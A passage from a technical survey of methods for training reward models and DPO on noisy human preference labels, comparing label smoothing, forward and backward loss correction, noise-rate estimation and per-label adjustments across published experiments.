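| 0.3 | 6.3 times | 15.6 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 68 times |

Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how many labels the model can pool. The next table gives the expected squared error in the learned probability when 90% of people prefer A and the noise rate is 0.2.

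| Labels pooled | No correction | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.218 | 0.166 | 0.534 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.005 |

Smoothing works best with up to three labels, the unmodified loss with four to thirteen, and backward correction with fourteen or more. The exact thresholds are specific to this example, but the order holds generally for clear preferences. Either smoothing or correction can therefore be best at the same noise rate, depending on the number of labels. A preference dataset rarely has fourteen labels for one pair, so the relevant count is the number of different pairs the model treats as similar, and nobody can read that number directly from a large network.

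### A loss with no lower bound

As the margin m grows, L(m) approaches zero while −εm/(1 − 2ε) falls without bound, so the backward loss on a single record has no minimum. When the loss is averaged over many labels, opposite labels on similar pairs keep the margin finite, but a finite dataset may not contain enough of them.

If a share s of the labels on similar pairs favors A, the average target is (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When s is above 1 − ε, this target exceeds 1, and the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. Suppose that everyone prefers A, ε is 0.2 and the model pools ten labels. In 38% of such groups, nine or ten labels will favor A by chance, which puts the target above 1. If a network instead memorizes each pair separately, every recorded label has a target of 1.33, whether or not it is correct, and the gradient with respect to the margin never falls below one third in size. Chowdhury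 and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming bounded weights, but training does not enforce that bound by itself.

Smoothing does the opposite and caps each margin, at 1.39 when α = 0.2. Forward correction is between the two. It doesn't cap margins, but its loss cannot fall below −log(1 − ε), which is 0.22 when ε = 0.2, and increasing the margin beyond 4 barely reduces the loss.

The table shows how far the loss can fall on Waveform, a small two-class dataset. It gives Wei and colleagues' results for several noise rates and smoothing weights, with the weights halved to match the definition of α used here.

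| Smoothing weight α | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| −0.125 | −36.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| −0.33 | −333 | −28.4 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| −0.75 | −97.4 | −61,893 | −95.0 | 0.19 |

When the weight matches the noise rate, the loss returns to about 0.2, close to the 0.18 on clean labels. A weight too strong for the noise pushes the loss far below zero. On larger image datasets, training with negative weights from the start often led to poor solutions, so Wei and colleagues also tried starting from a model already trained with the ordinary loss.

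### The "unbiased" losses of 2025 and 2026

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose the Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss and a DPO version, UDPO. With a = ε/(1 − ε), the loss is

−log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)].

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε turns it into (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). URM is therefore forward correction with a constant dropped, as the paper's derivation shows, and has the same gradient. It is also the likelihood that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down in 2024 and set aside as biased. They call a loss unbiased if its average equals the clean loss, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues use the word to mean that the best model under the loss is the right one.

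Their analysis does add something useful about the size of the updates. The push peaks at a margin of ½ log a, where it equals (1 − √a)/(1 + √a). At ε = 0.2 the peak is only one third, at a margin of about −0.7, and at ε = 0.4 it is about a tenth. A developer who switches to forward correction without raising the learning rate may simply be training more slowly. The normalized versions, α-URM and α-UDPO, divide by the peak so that the largest push is always 1. (The α in those names is a scaling constant, not a smoothing weight.)

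Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, apply backward correction to a kind of DPO in which annotators score each segment of a response. Their printed formula has the same loss in both terms, so the correction cancels out; the second term should contain the loss on the reversed pair. They consider whole flips unrealistic for such data and also model small errors in the 0-to-4 scores. During training, they lower the preferred response's segment scores and raise the rejected response's by a random amount between 0 and 1. This is closer to smoothing than to correction because it adds noise instead of removing it.

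### When the assumed rate is wrong

Let ε̂ be the rate that the developer assumes. If 75% of people prefer A, as in the necklace example, and the true noise rate is 0.2, then 65% of the labels favor A. Either correction pulls the model toward a probability of (0.65 − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂):

| Assumed rate | Learned probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.75 | 1.10 |
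| 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.95 |
| 0.35 or more | 1 | No limit |

The model ranks A first in every row. Assuming too little noise leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but assuming too much can cause a larger error by turning a moderate preference into an unlimited one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that their loss still has the right optimum when the assumed error rate is too high, and they recommend setting that rate high enough to cover whatever noise there may be. The proof assumes that every true preference is certain, which makes the correct margin infinite, so no correction can overshoot it. This assumption is reasonable when one response is a refusal and the other leaks a home address, but it fails for close calls and matters of taste, which make up much of the disagreement in preference data. The advice may still be sound for a developer who needs only the order of responses, but not for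 one who needs the size of the margins.

They extend the argument to instance-dependent noise by setting ε̂ to the highest rate of any pair, which rests on the same assumption. Without that assumption, using one rate for all pairs distorts some more than others. Suppose an easy pair has a 90% preference for response A and a noise rate of 0.05, a hard pair has a 60% preference for A and a rate of 0.35, and the developer assumes the average rate, 0.2. The easy pair's labels favor A 86% of the time, which the correction raises to 110%, so training pushes the margin up without limit. The hard pair's labels favor A 53% of the time, which the correction raises to only 55%, so the margin is 0.20 instead of 0.41. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) similarly criticizes uniform rates and fits a separate rate to each pair.

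The damage is worse when the errors depend on some feature of the responses. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates raters whose errors depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. A pair one standard deviation higher on that feature is about seven times as likely to have its label flipped. If most of the labels for some pairs are wrong, the correction pushes the learned preference further in the wrong direction. For example, when only 40% of labels favor the better response, assuming ε = 0.2 lowers its learned probability from 40% to 33%.

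Correcting a quality classifier's loss requires a separate error rate for each class. Suppose raters mark 10% of good responses bad and 30% of bad ones good. Backward correction then gives a "good" label the target 1.17 for good and −0.17 for bad, and a "bad" label the target 1.5 for bad and −0.5 for good. The "bad" label gets the more extreme target because raters seldom apply it by mistake. Wei and colleagues show that a single smoothing weight can't correct for two different error rates. It leaves the model overconfident about the class with the lower error rate and underconfident about the other.

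### Estimating the error rate

The labels alone don't determine the noise rate ε. If 74% of the labels on similar pairs favor A, ε could be 0 with a true preference of 74%, 0.1 with 80%, 0.2 with 90%, or 0.26 with 100%. More labels of the same kind would make the 74% more precise but would not show which of these cases is true. Every estimate of ε therefore requires a further assumption.

One way to estimate ε is to trust the Bradley-Terry model, which implies that people should almost never choose the worse response when the difference in reward is large. If they still do so 5% of the time, the estimate of ε is 5%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) does this by fitting the rate of random answers along with the rest of the preference model, using cross-validation. It also notes that Christiano and colleagues did not say how they chose their rate of 10%.

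*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits the reward model on one part of the comparisons and estimates the flip rate on the rest. Estimating the rate on the training data underestimates it, because a model that has memorized the flipped labels assigns them high probability. The paper also notes that the rate is identifiable only if it is below one half, much as the Dawid-Skene model requires raters who do better than chance.

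*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar method for image classification. It first trains a network without correction, then estimates the noise matrix from the network's output probabilities. For preference pairs, if a well-calibrated network's most confident predictions reach only 80%, the error rate ε is about 0.2. The estimate is too low if the network is overconfident, and too high if people disagree about even the clearest pairs.

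Asking raters the same question twice is a more direct way to estimate the error rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice 68% of the time when asked again. If every change came from independent slips at one constant rate, that rate would be 20%. But close calls also make people change their minds, so 20% is better read as a rough upper limit on the rate of slips, based on only 75 repeats.

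In practice, developers mostly tune ε like any other setting. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on HH-RLHF and got the best accuracy on held-out pairs with 0.1, although other estimates of that dataset's noise run from 25% to 39%. Those estimates could still be right, because a higher ε also increases variance, so with limited data the best setting can be well below the true rate. Published advice also varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 0.05 to 0.2 as covering most annotation noise, without giving evidence, while Wang, Liu and colleagues repeat the 20–40% figure but still tune ε.

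## Experiments on how much to smooth

Label smoothing and loss correction often both help image classifiers at the same noise rate, which is surprising because they move a label's target in opposite directions. Most of this work on image classifiers dates from 2020 to 2022, and the researchers usually added the label errors themselves. It is now mainly of historical interest, but the later tests on preference data are few and small, and are hard to interpret without it.

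### Image classifiers with 20% random errors

Lukasik and colleagues assigned random labels to 20% of the training images in ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, and left the test labels unchanged. They trained the same network with several smoothing weights, and with forward correction at several assumed error rates. Their smoothing weight includes the share that returns to the recorded class, which α excludes. With 1,000 classes that share is negligible, so their weight of 0.2 is nearly the same as α = 0.2 here.

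| Weight or assumed rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.86% | 71.12% | 71.55% | 70.95% | 70.59% |
| Forward correction | 70.86% | 73.04% | 73.17% | 73.35% | 72.92% |

Smoothing gained 0.7 points at best and lost 0.3 at the highest weight. Forward correction gained at least two points at every assumed noise rate, including rates far from the true one.

Smoothing did better on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with 10 categories. The next table shows test accuracy with 20% of labels flipped, averaged over five runs. Every method used a weight of 0.1, so the corrections assumed half the true noise.

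| Dataset and network | Ordinary loss | Smoothing | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 56 layers | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |

Backward correction has the strongest theoretical justification of the three methods, but here it did worse than the ordinary loss except at much higher assumed error rates. Knowing the form of the noise also mattered. When the team estimated the error rates from a trained network's outputs, forward correction reached 57.3% in the first row, barely above the ordinary loss.

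To find out where smoothing's gain came from, they scored the smaller network on the CIFAR-100 training images against the correct labels.

| Smoothing weight | Correctly labeled images | Mislabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 39.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 48.6% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 53.0% |

The mislabeled images, a fifth of the data, account for about two thirds of the overall improvement. Accuracy on them rose by 13 points, while the share on which the network repeated the wrong label fell by less than 10 points. Smoothing must therefore also have corrected some predictions that had matched neither the true label nor the recorded one.

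A smoothing weight of 0.2 gave better accuracy than 0.1 on these images but worse calibration than no smoothing. Loss correction hurt calibration more. At an assumed noise rate of 0.2, the calibration error rose from 0.111 with the ordinary loss to 0.165 with forward correction and 0.266 with backward correction. The guarantees for both corrections require plenty of data and a model that doesn't memorize it, and discounting the noise in the loss makes an already overconfident network even more confident.

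These experiments also qualify the finding by Müller and colleagues that smoothed networks make poor teachers. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, a student of a smoothed teacher reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a student of an ordinary teacher. On CIFAR-100 the gain was only half a point for the smaller network and 1.3 points for the larger. The information that smoothing erases seems to matter less when much of what an ordinary teacher would pass on is wrong.

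### When the best weight turns negative

Wei and colleagues also tested negative weights, where smoothing becomes a correction. The results below are theirs for Splice, a small two-class dataset of DNA sequences, with the weights halved to match the definition of α used here.

| α | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **98.0%** | 94.6% | 91.9% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
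| 0.2 | 97.8% | 94.8% | 92.2% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| 0 | 97.6% | 94.8% | 92.6% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| −0.2 | 96.1% | **95.6%** | 92.8% | 88.0% | 81.7% |
| −1 | 95.2% | 94.6% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 83.0% |
| −4 | 94.3% | 94.6% | **93.9%** | **91.5%** | **84.5%** |

The theory correctly predicts the direction in which the best α changes with noise, but not the size of the change. If the best α for clean labels is 0.4, the rule from the previous section never gives a negative α, even with 40% of labels flipped. If it is zero, the rule gives −0.75 at 30% noise. The best result at that noise rate came at −4, the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be even lower.

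This overshooting probably helps accuracy because accuracy doesn't depend on confidence. At α = −4, the gradient of each record's loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude between 4 and 5 whatever the model predicts, so a label that contradicts the model has a gradient at most 25% larger than one that agrees. Under the ordinary loss, the contradicting label's gradient is about seven times as large at a margin of 2. Training with an extreme negative weight is therefore close to counting labels, which works well for finding the more common label but gives very poor probability estimates.

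Results on CIFAR are similar but less consistent. With 60% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, the ordinary loss reached 75.3% accuracy, the best positive weight 74.2% and the best negative weight 77.4%. At 20%, positive and negative weights tied at 88.9%. When labels were flipped between particular pairs of classes instead of at random, positive smoothing did better at 20% noise, with 90.5% against 89.7%. On clean labels, every nonzero weight, positive or negative, beat zero by 0.9 to 2.1 points. Label noise can't explain that gain, and the ordinary-loss baseline may have been weak.

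Small differences here are weak evidence for other reasons too. Wei and colleagues picked the best weights by accuracy on clean test labels, which a developer with noisy data doesn't have. They also ran backward correction on CIFAR-10 alongside a version rewritten as negative smoothing. The two are equivalent in theory under this kind of noise, but the original and rewritten versions scored 84.8% and 87.3% at 20% noise, 83.4% and 81.7% at 40%, and 71.5% and 75.8% at 60%. Wei and colleagues attributed the gaps to warm-up training, errors in the estimated noise rates and different settings. Since two theoretically equivalent versions of a loss can differ by two to four points, a two-point lead for one method over another in a different paper is weak evidence that the method is better.

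The experiments also covered real human labeling errors. On Clothing1M, a large set of mislabeled clothing photos, the ordinary loss scored 68.9%, backward correction 69.1%, forward correction 69.8%, the best positive smoothing weight 73.4% and the best negative weight 74.2%. Negative weights beat positive ones by half a point or less on three versions of CIFAR-10 relabeled by people, and by 2.8 points on the relabeled CIFAR-100. The ordinary and corrected scores came from a public leaderboard, so only the scores for positive and negative weights are directly comparable.

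### Film reviews with 40% of preferences flipped

Chowdhury and colleagues ran the cleanest test on preferences. They had GPT-2 large read the first 20 tokens of a film review and complete it as a positive review. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The model wrote four reviews for each opening, which makes six pairs, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward. They flipped 40% of the labels, trained the model on 10,000 of these pairs, and then measured the average true reward of newly written reviews.

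| Training steps | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99, so the correction recovered all the performance lost to the noise. Two other preference losses, a squared loss and a hinge loss, scored 0.82 and 0.90 respectively.

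The same team then trained a separate reward model on the noisy pairs and tuned the language model against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. The final rewards were 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with backward correction. Smoothing clearly beat the ordinary loss here, although it had come last in the first half of the experiment.

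Robust DPO's lead is convincing, but the five-point gap between plain and conservative DPO is much less so. The large standard deviations in the paper describe individual reviews, not repeated training runs. They are almost exactly what one would get if every review scored either 0 or 1, so a mean of 0.88 amounts to about 12% of reviews coming out negative. The tables don't show how much a second run would differ. Within a single run, plain DPO fell from 0.93 to 0.72 and then rose to 0.88, and conservative DPO was ahead of it at 400 steps.

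The setting is also nearly ideal for loss correction. The flips were random, their rate was known, and the pairs had clear winners, so correction was unlikely to make the model certain about pairs that were close calls.

### Why smoothing may hurt DPO and help a reward model

One plausible reason is that DPO's margin measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, so a loss with a smaller target margin changes the model's behavior less. Suppose everyone really prefers A and 40% of labels are flipped. If the model generalizes across similar pairs, the ordinary loss has a target probability of 0.6 and a target margin of 0.41. If Chowdhury and colleagues also set α to 0.4, as the derivation of conservative DPO suggests, smoothing lowers the target probability to 0.52 and the margin to 0.08. Training then does almost nothing to make the model write more positive reviews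 than it did before.

A reward model can remain useful after the same shrinkage. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the score as long as the better review scores higher, whether by 0.41 or 0.08, so any stability the reward model gains from smoothing is a real benefit. However, a strong penalty for moving away from the initial model would outweigh small rewards, just as it would in DPO. Some developers avoid this problem by standardizing rewards during PPO, which cancels any uniform shrinkage. Wang and colleagues do this with GRAM, the generative reward model described earlier.

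Differences in training speed could also explain the results. At a margin of zero, with ε and α both at 0.4, each record's gradient weight is 2.5 under robust DPO, 0.5 under DPO and 0.1 under conservative DPO. At equal learning rates, robust DPO would therefore start out learning 25 times as fast as conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret their results this way, as confirmation of their formula for these weights. But optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient and would remove most of the difference. Conservative DPO's score also hardly moved between step 200 and step 1,000, which suggests that the model had settled rather than that it was still learning slowly. The limit on the margin seems the better explanation, although an experiment with several learning rates would be needed to tell.

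### Real dialogue data

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison on the HH-RLHF dialogues without adding noise. They compared each model's answers with the responses the original raters had chosen. Llama 2 13B judged the smaller model's answers, and GPT-4 judged the larger model's. The table gives the improvement in win rate over the model before preference training.

| Method | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 7B |
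|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO, α = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The methods rank in the same order as in the film reviews, and the two models differ greatly in size, so chance is a less likely explanation for conservative DPO's poor results. The comparison still favors robust DPO a little, because the team tried four values of ε for it and then used the best one as conservative DPO's smoothing weight. A weight of 0.02 or 0.05 might have done less harm.

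GRAM tests the smoothing weight in the most detail and finds that smoothing helped. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection, first to write both responses and then to pick the better one. They added no label noise. On 1,000 held-out pairs from the same collection, accuracy peaked at 71.9% with a weight of about 0.01. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources, it peaked at 85.1% with a weight of 0.1. Above 0.1, accuracy fell on both.

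So the best weight differed tenfold between two tests of the same model. The best weight on the held-out pairs is uncertain, though, because GRAM's score of 70.4% at α = 0.1 was only 15 pairs out of 1,000 below the peak of 71.9%. The team also chose 0.1 partly for its RewardBench score, so 85.1% slightly overestimates performance on new data.

A second experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter model, compares GRAM's smoothing with a "vanilla" version. GRAM's version moves probability only between the answers "A" and "B". The paper doesn't define the vanilla version, but it probably spreads probability over every token the model can produce.

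| Model | Smoothing | Held-out pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | None | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| GRAM | Vanilla | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| GRAM | Between A and B | 70.6% | 83.6% |
| Plain generative model | None | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Plain generative model | Vanilla | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| Plain generative model | Between A and B | 66.7% | 80.2% |

If that reading of "vanilla" is right, it would explain why vanilla smoothing gained the least. A weight of 0.1 spread over roughly 128,000 tokens gives the losing answer less than a millionth of the probability. The target margin between A and B is then about 14 instead of 2.2, which hardly restrains the preference. Each gain in the table is small enough to be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction.

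Gains in accuracy also carried over to the trained language model. With vanilla smoothing, the plain 8-billion-parameter reward model improved by just 0.7 points on RewardBench and lost 0.8 on another test set, HHH-Alignment. Yet a language model tuned against it with PPO won 8.8% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, up from 6.8% with the unsmoothed reward model. Tuning against GRAM gave 12.6%. Smoothing also helped in the film-review experiments when the language model was trained through a separate reward model instead of directly on the labels. The benchmark normally has 805 prompts, so a two-point gain is about 16 prompts.

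### A smoothed loss in simulated control

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested smoothing on a simulated robot that learns to walk from comparisons of short clips. A simulated teacher answered 500 queries and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. They tested α = 0.05 over five runs, and describe the gains as marginal in the appendix but say in a footnote to the main text that smoothing was not effective.

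Lee and colleagues took the adjustment from Christiano and colleagues but applied it to the label instead of the model's prediction. That turns forward correction into smoothing, which has the opposite effect on the learned margin, so the weak result is not evidence against the original method. The B-Pref reward model also averaged three networks, which removes some of the variance that smoothing might otherwise have reduced.

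### What explains the conflicts

Noise level explains much of the disagreement among the image results, where positive smoothing weights were competitive at 20% noise but fell behind at 60%. It explains less of the disagreement among the preference results, because smoothing both helped and hurt at 40% noise.

The same noise rate also removes more signal from preference pairs than from images, because random errors on images scatter over many wrong classes, while every error on a pair lands on the only alternative. With K classes, symmetric noise at rate ε multiplies the distance between the label probabilities and a uniform guess by 1 − Kε/(K − 1). For ImageNet at 20% noise, that leaves 80% of the signal, the same as flipping 10% of preferences. Flipping 60% of CIFAR-10 labels leaves a third of the signal, and flipping 40% of preferences leaves a fifth, so the film reviews were noisier in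 this sense than anything in the CIFAR tables. A smoothing weight taken from an image paper with 20% noise was therefore chosen for a much easier problem than preference data with 20% noise.

The length of training matters because smoothing discourages memorization, which takes time. Lukasik and colleagues trained on the CIFAR images for about 160 passes. The film-review models trained on each pair fewer than two times, and GRAM trained on each labeled pair once. Smoothing should therefore have less memorization to prevent in preference training, which fits the DPO results. GRAM's gain after a single pass fits less well, unless large models learn shortcuts from the labels faster than small image networks do.

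The choice of measure can change the answer on its own. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, consider a network that memorizes its training labels completely and gives each one a probability of 1 − α. Scored against the correct labels, its average loss is

−(1 − ε) log(1 − α) − ε log α,

which is lowest at α = ε. With 20% of labels wrong, the loss is 0.50 at α = 0.2 and 0.93 at α = 0.01. Accuracy is 80% in both cases. Smoothing has improved the loss a great deal without correcting one prediction.

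A model that pools many similar labels needs the opposite treatment, a weight of −0.33 at the same noise rate. Real networks fall between the two, which may be why smoothing and correction can each beat the ordinary loss. Chen and colleagues' theory uses training examples with corrected labels as a stand-in for new examples. This is a weakness, because a network that has memorized its training examples may behave quite differently on new ones. Still, in their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the pattern of test losses looked much like the one the formula predicts.

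They also calculate that when the test labels contain the same errors, the loss is lowest at α = 2ε(1 − ε), or 0.32 in this example. Held-out preferences are normally as noisy as the training set, so choosing α by held-out loss will tend to select too much smoothing.

For preference models, how the scores are used seems to matter most. Smoothing lowered the final result in both DPO experiments and raised it in both experiments that used a separate reward model with PPO. This pattern comes from two research groups, with no repeated runs, and none of the experiments varied the noise rate, the smoothing weight and the training method independently. The evidence is also old for the field, with language models ranging from GPT-2 large to Llama 3.2. More recent work tends to treat label smoothing and loss correction as starting points to improve on. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference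 Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) object that earlier remedies often assume a particular form of noise or apply a fixed rule, and they learn a weight for each pair instead. In their tests on summaries and HH-RLHF dialogues, this improved on several versions of DPO, most clearly at medium or high rates of random label flips.

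## Adjusting each label separately

Correcting every label by one average noise rate overcorrects some labels and undercorrects others. Methods that adjust each label separately try to find the labels that are probably wrong. Most of them flag a label when a model trained on the data predicts the opposite choice.

### Four things to do with a doubtful label

Even if every label is equally likely to flip, some look more doubtful than others once a model has scored the responses. Let s = σ(m) be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

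c = (1 − ε)s / [(1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s)].

With ε = 0.2, c is 0.97 at a margin of 2 and 0.35 at a margin of −2. Forward correction uses c implicitly, because its push on the margin is c − s, the same as when training toward a soft label of c. But with a constant ε, it can't account for raters mislabeling some pairs more often than others.

A developer can soften a doubtful label, flip it, reweight it or remove it. For each option, the table shows how strongly the record pushes the margin up when the margin is −2 and c is 0.35.

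| Adjustment | What changes | Push |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.88 |
| Soften | The target for the recorded choice drops to 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Flip | The winner and loser swap places | −0.12 |
| Reweight | The loss shrinks to 35% of its size | 0.31 |
| Remove | The pair leaves the training set | 0 |

Softening and reweighting have similar effects at this margin, but only softening gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin, which is −0.6 for a soft label of 0.35. The loss on a reweighted hard label keeps falling as the margin moves further in the label's direction, so a model that trains long enough can still memorize the label.

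### Ten reward models score every pair

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of doubtful preference labels. It is the peer-reviewed account of the ten reward models from earlier sections, which the team built on Llama 2 7B. A pair's *preference strength*, written μ here, is the average of the ten models' margins for that pair. It was negative for about 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs and about 15% of the pairs in OpenAI's summarization data.

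In one pair with a strength of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The response labeled as better says only that this is a tough one, while the other gives a paragraph of sensible advice, so few people would agree with the label.

The earlier comparison with GPT-4 on held-out pairs also covered those with a strength near zero.

| Group of 500 pairs | Recorded labels that match GPT-4 |
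|---|---|
| Lowest strength | 16.4% |
| Strength closest to zero | 54.4% |
| Highest strength | 95.6% |

The held-out set has about 17,000 pairs, so the first row describes only the lowest 3%. Its error rate doesn't apply to all pairs with negative strength, because many of those have strengths near zero, where the recorded label matches GPT-4 only slightly more than half the time.

Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on held-out labels, and those trained on the next two were close to chance. When the team flipped every label in the two weakest tenths, those pairs became about as useful as ordinary data.

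These labels contain information that runs against the pattern in the rest of the dataset, but they aren't necessarily mistakes. Raters with consistent but unusual preferences would produce the same result, because a model trained only on their labels would also predict everyone else's badly.

### Flipping, margins and soft labels compared

Flipping labels is risky unless the model is more accurate than the raters. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, raters err on 20%, and their errors are independent. The model then contradicts the label on 38% of pairs, made up of 14% where the label is wrong and 24% where the model is wrong. Flipping every contradicted label would replace the raters' error rate of 20% with the model's 30%. A developer therefore has to flip labels only where the model is unusually reliable. In their main experiments on HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues flipped only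 the weakest 10%.

The paper's second method, the *adaptive margin*, trains the model to put a wider gap between responses when the preference is strong. The loss is −log σ(m − μ). The printed formula has μ outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training. When m is 2, raising μ from 0 to 5 increases the push to widen the gap from 0.12 to 0.95. A negative μ shrinks the push but never reverses it, so the model can still slowly learn a wrong label.

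The third method turns μ into a soft label, with σ(μ) as the target for the recorded choice. This target is 0.003 for the unhelpful reply about studying, 0.50 for the question about running routines and 0.9999 for the refusal to give a singer's address. The loss is lowest when the new reward model's margin equals μ, so the model learns to reproduce the average of the ten models. Once those ten have scored a pair, the recorded label has no further influence, because swapping the winner and loser also reverses the sign of μ, which leaves the loss unchanged.

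With the ordinary loss, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs peaked at around 4,500 steps, nearly one full pass through the data, and then fell. With the adaptive margin alone, accuracy fell less. Flipping and soft labels kept it stable.

The team then used each reward model to train a language model. GPT-4 Turbo compared each language model's answers with those of one trained on the ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts per category. The table gives wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

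| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Flipping and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels from μ | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

On harmful prompts, the methods that changed doubtful labels won far more often than the margin alone. Flipping didn't improve helpfulness, and soft labels' 24 to 16 lead there could be chance. For Reddit summaries, where fewer labels were doubtful, the margin helped more than flipping. Training stopped after one pass for all the reward models, when the ordinary one was still close to its best, so late overfitting doesn't explain these gains.

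Soft labels also helped on the strongest tenth of the pairs, whose labels are the least likely to be wrong. A model trained on these pairs with hard labels overfits quickly. A fixed soft label, apparently 0.8 for the recorded choice, slowed the overfitting, but accuracy still fell later in training. Soft labels that varied with μ worked better. On a group of nearly tied pairs, fixed soft labels made almost no difference. At least part of the benefit of soft labels therefore doesn't come from finding wrong labels.

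### Iterative Data Smoothing

Training ten reward models just to prepare the labels is expensive. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use one model and change the labels while it trains. A label y starts at 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each pass through the data, it becomes

new y = (1 − λ)y + λσ(d),

where d is the first response's score minus the second's. The number λ sets how much of the old label the model's prediction replaces, and it was 0.7 in the experiments with language models. A label of 1 becomes 0.92 if the model gives the recorded choice an 88% chance, and 0.38 if the model gives it 12%. The original label makes up 30% of the target after one pass, 9% after two and less than 3% after three.

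When the model has already learned the right proportion, this update reduces variance without adding bias. Suppose that 80% of the labels on similar pairs favor A and the model also gives A an 80% chance. One update changes the labels for A from 1 to 0.86 and the labels for B from 0 to 0.56. The average label is still 0.8, but the gap between the two values has shrunk from 1 to 0.3. Fixed smoothing would have moved the average toward one half. Because this method preserves the average, it does not undo random flips, which have already lowered it.

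Iterative smoothing helps most with rare comparisons. In an example from the paper, A should beat C 73% of the time, but the data contain only one comparison between them. If C wins it (a 27% chance), ordinary training keeps raising C's score above A's without limit. With iterative smoothing, one comparison barely changes the scores, so the model's prediction stays near 50%, and the method moves the label toward that prediction before the model can memorize the label.

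Zhu and colleagues prove that the method learns common comparisons accurately, but only while the labels have barely moved. A λ of 0.7 moves them a long way in one pass, so the evidence for using the method with language models is mostly experimental. For HH-RLHF, the team treated the preferences of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true ones. They drew labels at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities and used them to train smaller reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

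These models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data with the ordinary loss, but with iterative smoothing the test loss kept falling until it leveled off. In reinforcement learning, the true reward fell after a few thousand steps of training against the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one.

Every "wrong" label in this experiment came from a random draw between two options, so the experiment did not test mistakes that many human raters share. Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to return to the best saved version of the model after each pass, because a poor set of new labels could damage the model. This suggests that the model's errors can enter its own training data.

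### Confidence Aware Label Smoothing

Huang and colleagues keep the recorded labels but vary the smoothing weight α. The best weight for a pair depends on how many people prefer each response, and a single label can't show that. Their method, Confidence Aware Label Smoothing (CALS), therefore groups pairs for which the model makes equally confident predictions, so a forecast of 20% for one response counts as 80% for the other. In each group, it counts how often the labels contradict the model and sets

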